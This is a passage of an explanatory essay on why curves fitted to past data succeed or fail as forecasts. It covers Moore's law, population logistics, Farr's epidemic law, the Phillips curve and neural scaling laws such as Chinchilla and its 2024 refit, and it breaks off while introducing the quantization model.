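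An 18-fold increase in the research needed per doubling, over about 21 doublings, means that each one took about 15% more than the one before. If the industry had kept the same number of researchers as in the early 1970s, and if the difficulty of a doubling depends only on the density already reached, the first doubling would have taken two years, the second 2.3, the third 2.6 and so on. After 40 years, density would have doubled ten times instead of 20, so chips would be about 1,000 times as dense as at the start instead of a million times. The next doubling would take about eight years.

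The plot of transistors against time stayed straight because rising effort happened to cancel falling productivity. If effort had stayed constant, the plot would have bent visibly.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. By its count, density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first and unsurprisingly needed more people. This is a fair complaint about the phrase "harder to find", since each researcher now adds far more density than before. But a forecast still depends on whether the number of researchers can keep growing.

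Moore also worried about money. In his 1995 talk he recalled that a typical piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968 and expected it to cost $12 million within a couple of years. The most advanced printing machines now cost over $350 million each. Revenue had been growing fast enough to pay for this. But he calculated that if the trend continued, the chip industry would grow from about 0.1% of world output in 1986 to 1% by 2005, 10% by 2025 and the whole economy by the middle of the century. He said that growth had to slow, and that a share much above 1% would surprise him. In 2024 chip sales were about $630 billion, or 0.6% of world output.

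## Why did fitted laws of population, epidemics and inflation break?

Moore could put an upper limit on the chip industry because it can't be larger than the world economy. Forecasters rarely have an outside figure like that. In 1920 two researchers at Johns Hopkins University used the shape of past US population growth to estimate the largest population the country would ever reach. Their data did not determine that number well, and the country passed it in the 1960s. A 1990 forecast of the AIDS epidemic failed because AIDS doesn't spread under the conditions that make an epidemic rise and fall symmetrically. A British curve relating unemployment to wages broke because people changed how they set wages and prices once they expected inflation.

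### Pearl and Reed's ceiling

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion both to its present size and to the room left for more people. This leads to the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had derived and named decades earlier, as Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, recounts. They fitted it to the censuses of 1790 to 1910, and its final form was

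P = 197.27/(1 + 67.32·e^(−0.0313t)),

where P is the population in millions and t is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197.27 million. The curve was within 3.3% of all 13 counts.

In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940), Pearl, Reed and Kish compared the first curve with three new censuses, then fitted a second curve to all 16 counts. The census figures below come from *U.S. Population Data*, and all populations are in millions.

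| Year | Curve of 1920 | Curve of 1940 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | (fitted) | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | (fitted) | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | (fitted) | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The first curve forecast the population well for forty years. The second, which had a ceiling of 184 million, fitted the 16 counts more closely, with a typical error of 0.88 million instead of 1.37 million, but its forecast for 1950 was worse than the first curve's. By 2000 the population was 52% above the first curve.

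### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

A logistic curve has three constants, so three equally spaced counts N₀, N₁ and N₂ determine it. Verhulst's formula for the ceiling, which *A non-singular fractional-order logistic growth model with multi-scaling effects* reproduces, can be written

K = N₁(N₀N₁ + N₁N₂ − 2N₀N₂)/(N₁² − N₀N₂).

Fitted to the US census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, the logistic curve levels off at 197.27 million people. Fitted in 1850 to the counts for 1790 (3.929 million), 1820 (9.638 million) and 1850 (23.192 million), it would have levelled off at about 431 million.

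1. N₁² is 92.89 and N₀N₂ is 91.12, so the bottom of the fraction is 1.77.
2. The top is 762.8, so K is 431 million.
3. For an exponential, N₁² equals N₀N₂ exactly, and the bottom is zero.

The estimate therefore depends on a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the 1820 count is off by 1%.

| Count for 1820 | Ceiling (millions) | Forecast for 1910 (millions) |
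|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 219 | 95 |
| As counted | 431 | 112 |
| 1% lower | None | 137 |

In the last row, growth doesn't slow between the two periods, so no logistic curve fits and the forecast is exponential. The 1910 census counted 92 million. A 1% error is quite possible, since Pearl and colleagues thought the 1940 count might have an error of the same order as their 3.7% miss.

By 1910 the data constrained the fit much better. If the 1850 count were off by 1% in either direction, the three-point formula would put the ceiling between 191 and 205 million. But this range assumes logistic growth, in which the growth rate falls in a straight line as the population rises. On Pearl and Reed's curve, the population did not reach half its ceiling until 1914, after the last count they used. If the growth rate had fallen half as steeply from then on, the ceiling would have been 296 million,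 and the curve would have fit the 13 censuses exactly as well.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, make this argument for S-shaped curves in general. Choosing the logistic from among the curves that fit the early data gives a definite ceiling, but the certainty about it is "spurious". They also simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic as the cases accumulated. Until the epidemic began to slow, the fitted turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast, so a forecaster would have kept predicting an imminent slowdown.

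Pearl and Reed had part of a mechanism, since limited land and food explained why population growth should slow, but they had no separate measurement of how many people the land could support. They also said that the curve would hold only without a "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of conditions, and promised to fit a new logistic if one occurred. The baby boom after the Second World War might count as one, but they didn't specify how large a change had to be, so they could have excused almost any miss. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, they also suggested that a population might pass from one logistic to another before reaching the first ceiling, which makes the theory even harder to refute.

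A logistic curve fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, which is close to the 431 million from the 1850 calculation only by coincidence. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* notes that world population has also outgrown a series of predicted ceilings.

### Farr's law and the cattle plague

William Farr compiled the official statistics of deaths in England and Wales. In a report on the smallpox epidemic of 1837–39, which killed over 30,000 people, he looked at the ratio of each period's deaths to those of the period before. *The Epidemic Curve of Smallpox* quotes his description of the law of an epidemic as a "ratio of increase" that "goes on rapidly decreasing". If each ratio is the same fraction of the previous one, the deaths follow a symmetrical bell curve. This became known as Farr's law.

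Farr used a similar method on the cattle plague that reached Britain in 1865, after a member of parliament claimed that it would keep growing exponentially. New cases in four successive four-week periods were 9,597, 18,817, 33,835 and 47,191. Cases were still rising, but the ratio of each count to the one before went from 1.96 to 1.80 to 1.39, and it was falling faster. Farr continued this pattern and predicted about 43,000 cases for the next period, then 22,000, 5,000 and 500. The epidemic declined within months. Hackney's health report for 1865, in Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, was written during the plague and describes the deaths so far as matching Farr's curve "almost precisely".

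Farr correctly forecast the decline of the cattle plague, while the exponential forecast was badly wrong. But he didn't know why the ratios between successive case counts were falling. In February 1866 Parliament made the slaughter of infected cattle compulsory, which may account for part of the decline. By October the plague and the slaughter together had killed only about 5% of the country's cattle, so the disease had not run out of animals to infect.

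### The AIDS projection of 1990

In 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS in the Journal of the American Medical Association. They fitted it to the number of new American cases in each year from 1982 to 1987. In their fit, the ratio of one year's new cases to the previous year's was multiplied by 0.8647 each year. New cases would therefore rise 13.7% in 1988, then fall 1.7% in 1989 and 15.0% in 1990.

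The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) reported a forecast from a curve fitted to U.S. AIDS cases. The curve rose from 19,333 cases in 1987 to a peak of 21,978 in 1988, then fell to 18,363 in 1990 and 921 in 1995, for a total of about 200,000. Doctors actually reported more than 40,000 new cases in 1990 and about 74,000 in 1995, when the total passed 500,000. Health officials widened the definition of AIDS during those years, but this explains only part of the difference.

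Surveys of blood samples from the late 1980s already gave better information about future AIDS cases than the fitted curve did. They implied that about five times as many Americans had HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, as the forecast's total number of AIDS cases. Without treatment, most of them would eventually develop AIDS, but the curve did not account for these infections. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) describes this criticism, which appeared soon after the forecast.

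### When an epidemic should be symmetrical

In 1927 the Scottish researchers William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a model that lets us work out when Farr's law should hold. Let s be the fraction of people who can still catch the disease, i the fraction infected, and r the fraction who have recovered or died.

1. New infections occur at a rate βsi, and infected people recover or die at a rate γi, where β and γ are constants.
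2. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that s falls as e^(−R₀r). Here R₀ = β/γ, the number of people each case infects at the start.
3. Everyone is in one of the three groups, so i = 1 − r − s, and r grows at the rate γ(1 − r − e^(−R₀r)).
4. When R₀r is small, e^(−R₀r) is close to 1 − R₀r + R₀²r²/2. The growth rate of r is then about γr(R₀ − 1 − R₀²r/2).

The last line is the logistic equation again, so the running total of people who have recovered or died follows an S-shaped curve, and the daily numbers follow a symmetrical bell. But the approximation works only if R₀ is barely above 1. For R₀ = 1.1, 49% of the recoveries and deaths happen before the peak, so the daily curve is nearly symmetrical. For R₀ = 3, only 39% do, and the epidemic declines more slowly than it rose.

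The derivation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that β never changes, and that infected people become infectious immediately. AIDS in the United States met none of these conditions. Untreated HIV typically takes about ten years to cause AIDS, so the cases of the mid-1980s came from infections years earlier. The virus also spread through different groups of people at different times, and people changed their behaviour.

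A good fit doesn't show that these conditions hold. Kermack and McKendrick illustrated their bell-shaped approximation with plague deaths in Bombay, which it matched well. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* (Olson and Reluga, 2024) explains that people there were mostly catching plague from rats through fleas, in a seasonal cycle that had recurred since at least 1897. The curve fell at least partly because the season ended.

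Olson and Reluga propose a smallpox epidemic in Norwich in 1819 as a better example. Monthly deaths rose from 15 in April to 156 in June and fell to 10 in October. John Cross, a local surgeon, thought the disease had died "of starvation" because it had run out of people to infect. Even here, the basic model fits only if Cross made large errors or smallpox behaved differently then from how doctors now know it to behave. A model in which each person has a limited set of contacts agrees better with both Cross's account and modern knowledge of the disease.

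In 2020, an influential American model of COVID-19 again assumed symmetrical curves, after deaths in Wuhan had followed a roughly symmetrical one. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* examines how the model's early versions failed. In several places deaths fell more slowly than they had risen, so the model underestimated total deaths.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips, of the London School of Economics, published a curve relating unemployment to wages in Britain. He fitted it to data from 1861 to 1913:

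w = 9.638·u^(−1.394) − 0.900,

where u is the percentage of workers who are unemployed and w is the yearly percentage rise in wages. At 2% unemployment, the formula gives wage growth of 2.8%, and at 5.5% it gives almost none. Phillips then compared the curve with data from 1948 to 1957, and it fitted well. This was a much harder test than fitting the original data, since the new observations came decades later and after two world wars.

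In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for prices in the United States. They estimated that 3% unemployment would come with 4.5% inflation, and that stable prices would require about 5.5% unemployment. They called this a menu of choices for policymakers, but warned that it might change over time.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in 1967 and 1968 that it would change. Workers care about what their wages will buy. If they expect prices to rise by 5%, they will ask for 5% more just to stay where they are. In a simple version, inflation is

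π = πᵉ − b(u − u*),

where πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, b is a constant, and u* is the "natural" unemployment rate, at which inflation equals what people expect. Suppose that u* is 5%, b is 1, and people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's. Starting from zero inflation, a government that holds unemployment at 4% gets 1% inflation in the first year, 2% in the second and 10% in the tenth. If it then lets unemployment return to 5%, inflation stays at 10%. Someone who fitted a curve while people expected stable prices would have seen only the first step.

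American data from the next decade looked much more like this than like a fixed menu.

| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1970 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |

During the 1960s, inflation rose as unemployment fell, as the Phillips curve implied. By 1975 both were far higher than in 1965. At Britain's 1975 unemployment rate of about 4%, Phillips's formula gives wage growth of about 0.5%, but wages rose by roughly a quarter that year.

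The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have raised inflation whatever people had expected, so the figures for 1975 and 1980 are not a clean test. The figures for 1970 are better evidence because they came before the oil shock. Unemployment was slightly higher than in 1965, but inflation was more than three times as high. Friedman and Phelps also made their prediction before any of this happened.

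The historian of economics James Forder argues that it is largely a myth that governments of the 1960s, as is often said, deliberately used the Phillips curve to trade higher inflation for lower unemployment. Friedman and Phelps's argument doesn't depend on governments' motives, because policies that keep inflation high for long enough will change what people expect, whatever the reason for them.

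Robert Lucas generalized the argument in 1976. Economists were fitting equations to past data and using them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the fitted numbers depend partly on how people respond to the policies they expect, so a change of policy can change the numbers. Suppose households have mostly received temporary bonuses and have spent 30 cents of each extra dollar. An economist who uses that figure to predict the effect of a permanent tax cut will probably be wrong, because people spend much more of extra income they expect to last. The equation may fit every past year perfectly and still mispredict the effect of the new policy. It lacks invariance, the property of continuing to hold when someone changes the conditions.

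Acting on a forecast doesn't always break it. Moore's law survived because chip companies had a reason to hit its target. Workers and employers had no such reason to preserve the Phillips curve, and a worker who ignored inflation would have taken a real pay cut.

Lucas's argument also doesn't show how large the change will be. If a new policy differs only a little from past ones, or if people are slow to notice it, the old equation may still be accurate enough to use. Friedman guessed that the first effects of unexpected inflation would last two to five years, and that full adjustment might take a couple of decades.

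## What do neural scaling laws say, and how far have they held?

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas for how a neural network's loss falls as engineers enlarge the network or train it on more data. AI companies use them to plan training runs that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers can test the laws by choosing a network's size and data and measuring the result, whereas economists couldn't rerun the 1960s with different expectations of inflation. Researchers have used the laws to forecast the loss of very large models from much smaller ones, but have had to make two large corrections to them. A forecast of the loss also gives only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do.

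### Loss and compute

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so even the best possible model would have a loss above zero.

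The laws relate this number to the number of parameters, N (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of tokens it trains on, D, and the compute, C (the arithmetic operations used in training). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

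To fit a scaling law, researchers train many small networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and record the final losses. They choose a formula, adjust its constants to fit those losses, and use it to forecast the loss of a network too expensive to train more than once.

### The first power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data for machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. No theory explained the exponents, which ranged from −0.07 to −0.35 according to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. At −0.35, halving the error takes about seven times as much data, and at −0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as much.

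Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They related a model's loss to its number of parameters (N), the amount of training data (D) and the training compute (C). When only one of these limited the model, its loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), D^(−0.095) or C^(−0.050), respectively. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by 11%. They compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which leaves out most details of a gas's molecules.

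They also knew that the laws had to fail somewhere. A pure power law falls towards zero, but the loss on real text can't. Their fits also contradicted each other. Under their rule for spending compute efficiently, the amount of data grew so slowly that the data law allowed the loss to fall only as C^(−0.03), while the compute law predicted C^(−0.05). The two predictions met at about 9 × 10²³ operations and a loss of 1.7, although the compute estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to break down at or before that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, DeepMind trained a model with about two-thirds of that compute, having already found that the rule behind the contradiction was wrong.

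### How to divide compute between size and data

The rule was that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the best amount of training data as C^0.27. Under this rule, engineers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much data. Companies built much larger models while keeping the data at around 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about one token per parameter. MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on half a token per parameter.

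In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between model size and training data. First, they used the training curves to find the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute, and found that this best size grew as compute to the power 0.50. Second, they trained models of different sizes on each of nine compute budgets and fitted a parabola to find the best size for each budget, which gave an exponent of 0.49. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses, which gave 0.46. All three results imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

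They then tested this on the compute they had used for Gopher, almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. The best model for that budget should have had 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. In another collection of 62 tasks, it did worse than Gopher on only four. DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm and the mixture of text, which may explain part of the improvement, and it had only these two large runs to compare. But the improvement was large, and under the older rule a model a quarter of Gopher's size should have been worse.

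The main cause of the error was the training schedule. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, and engineers usually shrink the steps over a run, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule about 130 billion tokens long and estimated the loss of shorter runs from partway through it. The steps were still large at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule of the right length. With little compute, small models therefore looked best, because they could get further through the schedule. With more compute the bias shrank, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly traces the error to measurements from early in training.

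The range of model sizes also mattered. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. The best model size departs slightly from a power law as compute grows. The 2020 rule fitted its own data very well, but it lacked invariance because it depended on a schedule that the researchers had held fixed.

### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the final losses is

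L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The fitted values were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849, though the paper itself rounds the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28.

For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion:

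1. N^0.3392 is about 4,772, so the size term is 406.4/4,772 = 0.0852.
2. D^0.2849 is about 2,887, so the data term is 410.7/2,887 = 0.1423.
3. The loss is 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.9209.

If compute grows tenfold and is split equally between N and D, each grows by a factor of √10, or 3.16. The model then has 221 billion parameters and trains on 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms shrink to 0.0576 and 0.1025, and the loss falls by 3.5% to 1.8535. The typical probability of the right token rises from 14.6% to 15.7%.

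Under the 2020 power law, ten times the compute always cuts the loss by 11%. The Chinchilla formula gives almost the same figure, 9.9%, for a small model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The two formulas diverge for larger models, as the floor E becomes a larger share of the loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all are close to 0.05 when researchers fit a pure power law of compute. When they fit a floor such as E and measure only the loss above it, the exponent is about 0.154. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that the fitted law also depends on the range of compute and on which training runs researchers include.

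The formula also shows how to divide the compute:

1. The budget fixes the product of N and D, because C = 6ND.
2. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in N reduces the size term by as much as a 1% increase in D reduces the data term. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. N^α is then proportional to D^β. Combining this with the fixed product makes N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)).
4. With these constants the exponent is 0.2849/0.6241, or 0.46.

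For Chinchilla, the two sides of the equation in step 2 are 0.029 and 0.041. By DeepMind's own formula, Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more data.

### The refit of 2024

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed the same inconsistency. They calculated that the fitted constants called for about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind had given Chinchilla 20, in line with its two other methods. To check the fit, they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of a dot to an accuracy of about 0.01. Their fit to these runs was

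L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658.

The data exponent had risen from 0.28 to 0.37, and the best ratio was again about 20 tokens per parameter.

Rounding was part of the problem. Using 0.28 instead of 0.2849 makes the data term 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. But the unrounded constants also fitted worse than the new ones. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that this was because they had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging made each measured improvement in the fit so small that the fitting program stopped too early.

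The paper already contained one warning sign. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Each time DeepMind repeated the fit on a different sample of runs, the fitting program had barely moved from its starting values, so it gave nearly the same answer.

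The table compares the two sets of constants, always with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Constants of 2022 | Refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 1.854 | 1.921 |
| 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute | 1.773 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The billion-parameter model is inside the range of the data, and the two forecasts for it are almost identical. The other rows are extrapolations, and the gap between the forecasts grows from 0.05 to 0.12. Under the refit, reaching the loss that the original constants give for Chinchilla would take ten times Chinchilla's compute.

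The original E of 1.69 had also seemed to match the loss of 1.7 at which the 2020 laws contradicted each other. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that this loss might be the true unpredictability of text. The refit moved E to 1.82, so the match was probably a coincidence, especially since the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

### Forecasting the loss of GPT-4

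Forecasts of the loss can be good even when the constants are uncertain. In the table, the two fits' forecasts differ by about 3.5% after a tenfold increase in compute, although one data exponent is almost 30% larger than the other.

The best-known forecast from a scaling law is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The smallest models used about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, so OpenAI fitted the law over six orders of magnitude and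 extrapolated it over four more.

This is a much harder test than fitting existing data well, but OpenAI had made it easier by designing its training methods to behave the same at every scale. It trained the small models in the same way as GPT-4, so only the scale changed. OpenAI also chose to publish the forecast after it had succeeded. It did not publish GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

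Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, up to today's largest systems, but that scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and may break down beyond the levels of compute and data tried so far. The six orders of magnitude are evidence for a smooth decline in loss, but not for any particular set of constants, because researchers revised the constants along the way.

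Developers may run out of text before the scaling laws stop holding. The model in the table with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute would need 44 trillion tokens, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet contains about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Developers can reuse text, but the Chinchilla formula does not cover this, because DeepMind's models never saw the same text twice. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, report a finding that repeating text works well for up to about four passes through the data and adds almost nothing after about 16.

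### How well the runs determine the formula

Many different constants can fit the same runs. Suppose that every model in a study gets 20 tokens per parameter, so that D = 20N, and that α and β are equal. The formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^β)/N^α.

The measurements determine the sum in brackets but not A or B separately, so a researcher could fit these runs perfectly and still be unable to predict what would happen if the data grew and the model stayed the same size.

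In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted value of A for models trained on Wikipedia was 4.26 million with one selection of runs and 239 with another. In one selection, the fitted B was 50,200 for both Wikipedia and RedPajama, another collection of text. Two data sets would rarely give the same three digits by chance, so the fitting program may have reached a limit on the values it could try.

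The starting point can also affect the result, because the program improves the constants step by step and may get stuck at a set that isn't the best. The usual remedy, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), is to start from every point on a grid (4,500 for the original formula) and keep the best result. This doesn't help if the program stops at a limit the researchers set, because the constant then depends on that limit as well as the data.

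Chinchilla's formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a tiny model as for a huge one. The 2020 formula linked the two, so the benefit of more data depended on the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) combines the older link with Chinchilla's exponents and compares the two forms on several sets of training runs. On one set, Chinchilla's formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error roughly doubled for models bigger than those in the fit and tripled far outside the fitted range. Compared with Chinchilla's, the linked formula's error was roughly half as large inside the range, a third as large for bigger models, and nearly the same far outside.

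When *Skaling* fitted the formulas to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the error of Chinchilla's formula was four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The linked formula's error far outside the range was one-sixth of Chinchilla's. The linked formula probably describes these runs better, but it is also a fitted curve.

### Curves that bend or turn round

Sengupta and colleagues survey more than 50 studies and conclude that the laws don't always carry over to other kinds of network or training. The loss of image-recognition networks, for example, follows a power law and then levels off at very high compute. Some curves change slope partway, and others show performance worsening before it improves.

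The best-understood curve of this kind is double descent. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates it by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve. As the polynomial gains terms, the error on new points first falls, then rises as the polynomial begins to fit the noise, which is called overfitting. The error peaks when there are as many coefficients as samples, then falls again. Past the peak, many polynomials pass through every sample, and the usual fitting method picks one that relies mainly on the simple terms and uses the complicated ones only to absorb the noise.

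In this case, extrapolating would have made people too pessimistic. Textbook statistics described the fall and the rise, and anyone who extended the rise would have concluded that larger networks could only get worse. Kaplan and colleagues looked for a similar peak in their language models and didn't find one.

### From loss to abilities

Most people care about what a model can do, and the loss is an indirect measure of that. Suppose a sum counts as correct only if the model gets all ten tokens of the answer right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%, so a steady improvement on single tokens looks like a sudden new ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for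 nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the apparent jumps disappeared.

This explains some of the jumps, but abilities are still hard to forecast. Predicting a task score requires knowing how many steps the task takes and how likely the model is to get each one right, and neither can be worked out from the average loss over all text.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the errors in predicting task accuracy from loss. The usual method fits a logistic curve for each task that maps loss to accuracy. They tested it on 66 tasks and gave it the true future loss instead of a forecast, so all the error came from converting loss into accuracy. The predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. The error was about four times as large for model families outside the fit as for new runs of the models in it. Some tasks improved steadily with scale,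 some levelled off and some got worse.

Their alternative was a neural network trained on the records of other models, and its predictions were off by 1.99 points on average. The network was given each task's accuracy during the first 20% of a run, which the logistic curves were not, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But a version given only those early accuracies still beat the logistic curves, which used the model's exact loss, on nine of the ten main tasks. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use, for which the errors could be larger or smaller.

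Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a model's usefulness also depends on how much it costs to run, and smaller models are cheaper. By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, trained on twice as much data with the same compute, would have a loss of 1.979 instead of 1.974, and each token would cost roughly half as much to produce. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this is why developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

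Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-4.5's technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued the model anyway. They take this as a sign that more scaling may not bring a proportionate economic return. One product is thin evidence, since a company can withdraw a model for many reasons. But the formula gave reason to expect diminishing returns, since ten times the compute lowers the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by only about 3%.

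Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from further training after the main run and from letting models use more compute while they work on an answer, neither of which the Chinchilla formula covers. They also say that larger initial training runs still improve capabilities. A scaling law for the initial run can therefore continue to hold while explaining less and less of the differences between models.

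### The scaling hypothesis

People often treat the scaling laws as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the much broader claim that more compute will produce more intelligence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that the loss falls as a power of compute, from a strong version, that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls.

The argument from the weak version to the strong one is about compression. A model can't predict unseen text just by memorizing its training data, so it has to find patterns that summarize the data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that to predict the next token well enough, a model must understand the reality that produced the text. This last step is doubtful, because a compact summary of the data need not be a model of the world behind it. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits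 predicted positions almost perfectly, yet the forces implied by its predictions made no physical sense. The step may still hold for text, which is far more varied than orbits, but low loss alone doesn't establish it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the weak version of the scaling hypothesis is falsifiable but uninteresting, and that the strong version can't be falsified as it stands. Supporters of the strong version describe new abilities as unpredictable. Because they don't name the abilities in advance, they can count any that appears as a success and say that any missing one needs more compute. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis as people usually state it. Supporters could address it by publishing a list of abilities and the compute at which each should appear.

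The weak version is also harder to falsify than it looks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe it as a power law with an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35 and say that it would be refuted if the loss flattened. But the 2020 compute exponent, −0.05, was already outside that range, and the Chinchilla formula has a floor, so it predicts that the loss will flatten. Around Chinchilla's size, the total loss falls roughly as C^(−0.016), which a sceptic could call a plateau and a supporter could cite as what the formula predicts. Only a forecast with the constants fixed beforehand, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, can settle such a disagreement.

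## Can neural scaling laws be explained?

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately without knowing why loss follows a power law. Researchers have proposed two main kinds of explanation. In the first, the power law comes from the data. A few patterns in text matter often and many matter rarely, so if their frequencies follow a power law and a network learns the common ones first, its loss will follow a power law too. In the second, the power law comes from the way engineers build and train networks, so very different data should give the same exponents. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the data and checking whether the exponents change.

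### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues give the clearest version of the first explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, such as how to continue a numbered list, and that a network has either learned each one or not. They call these skills and facts quanta, after Planck's units of energy. The power law follows in five steps.

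1. Rank the skills by how often they are useful. Skill number k helps to predict a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1).
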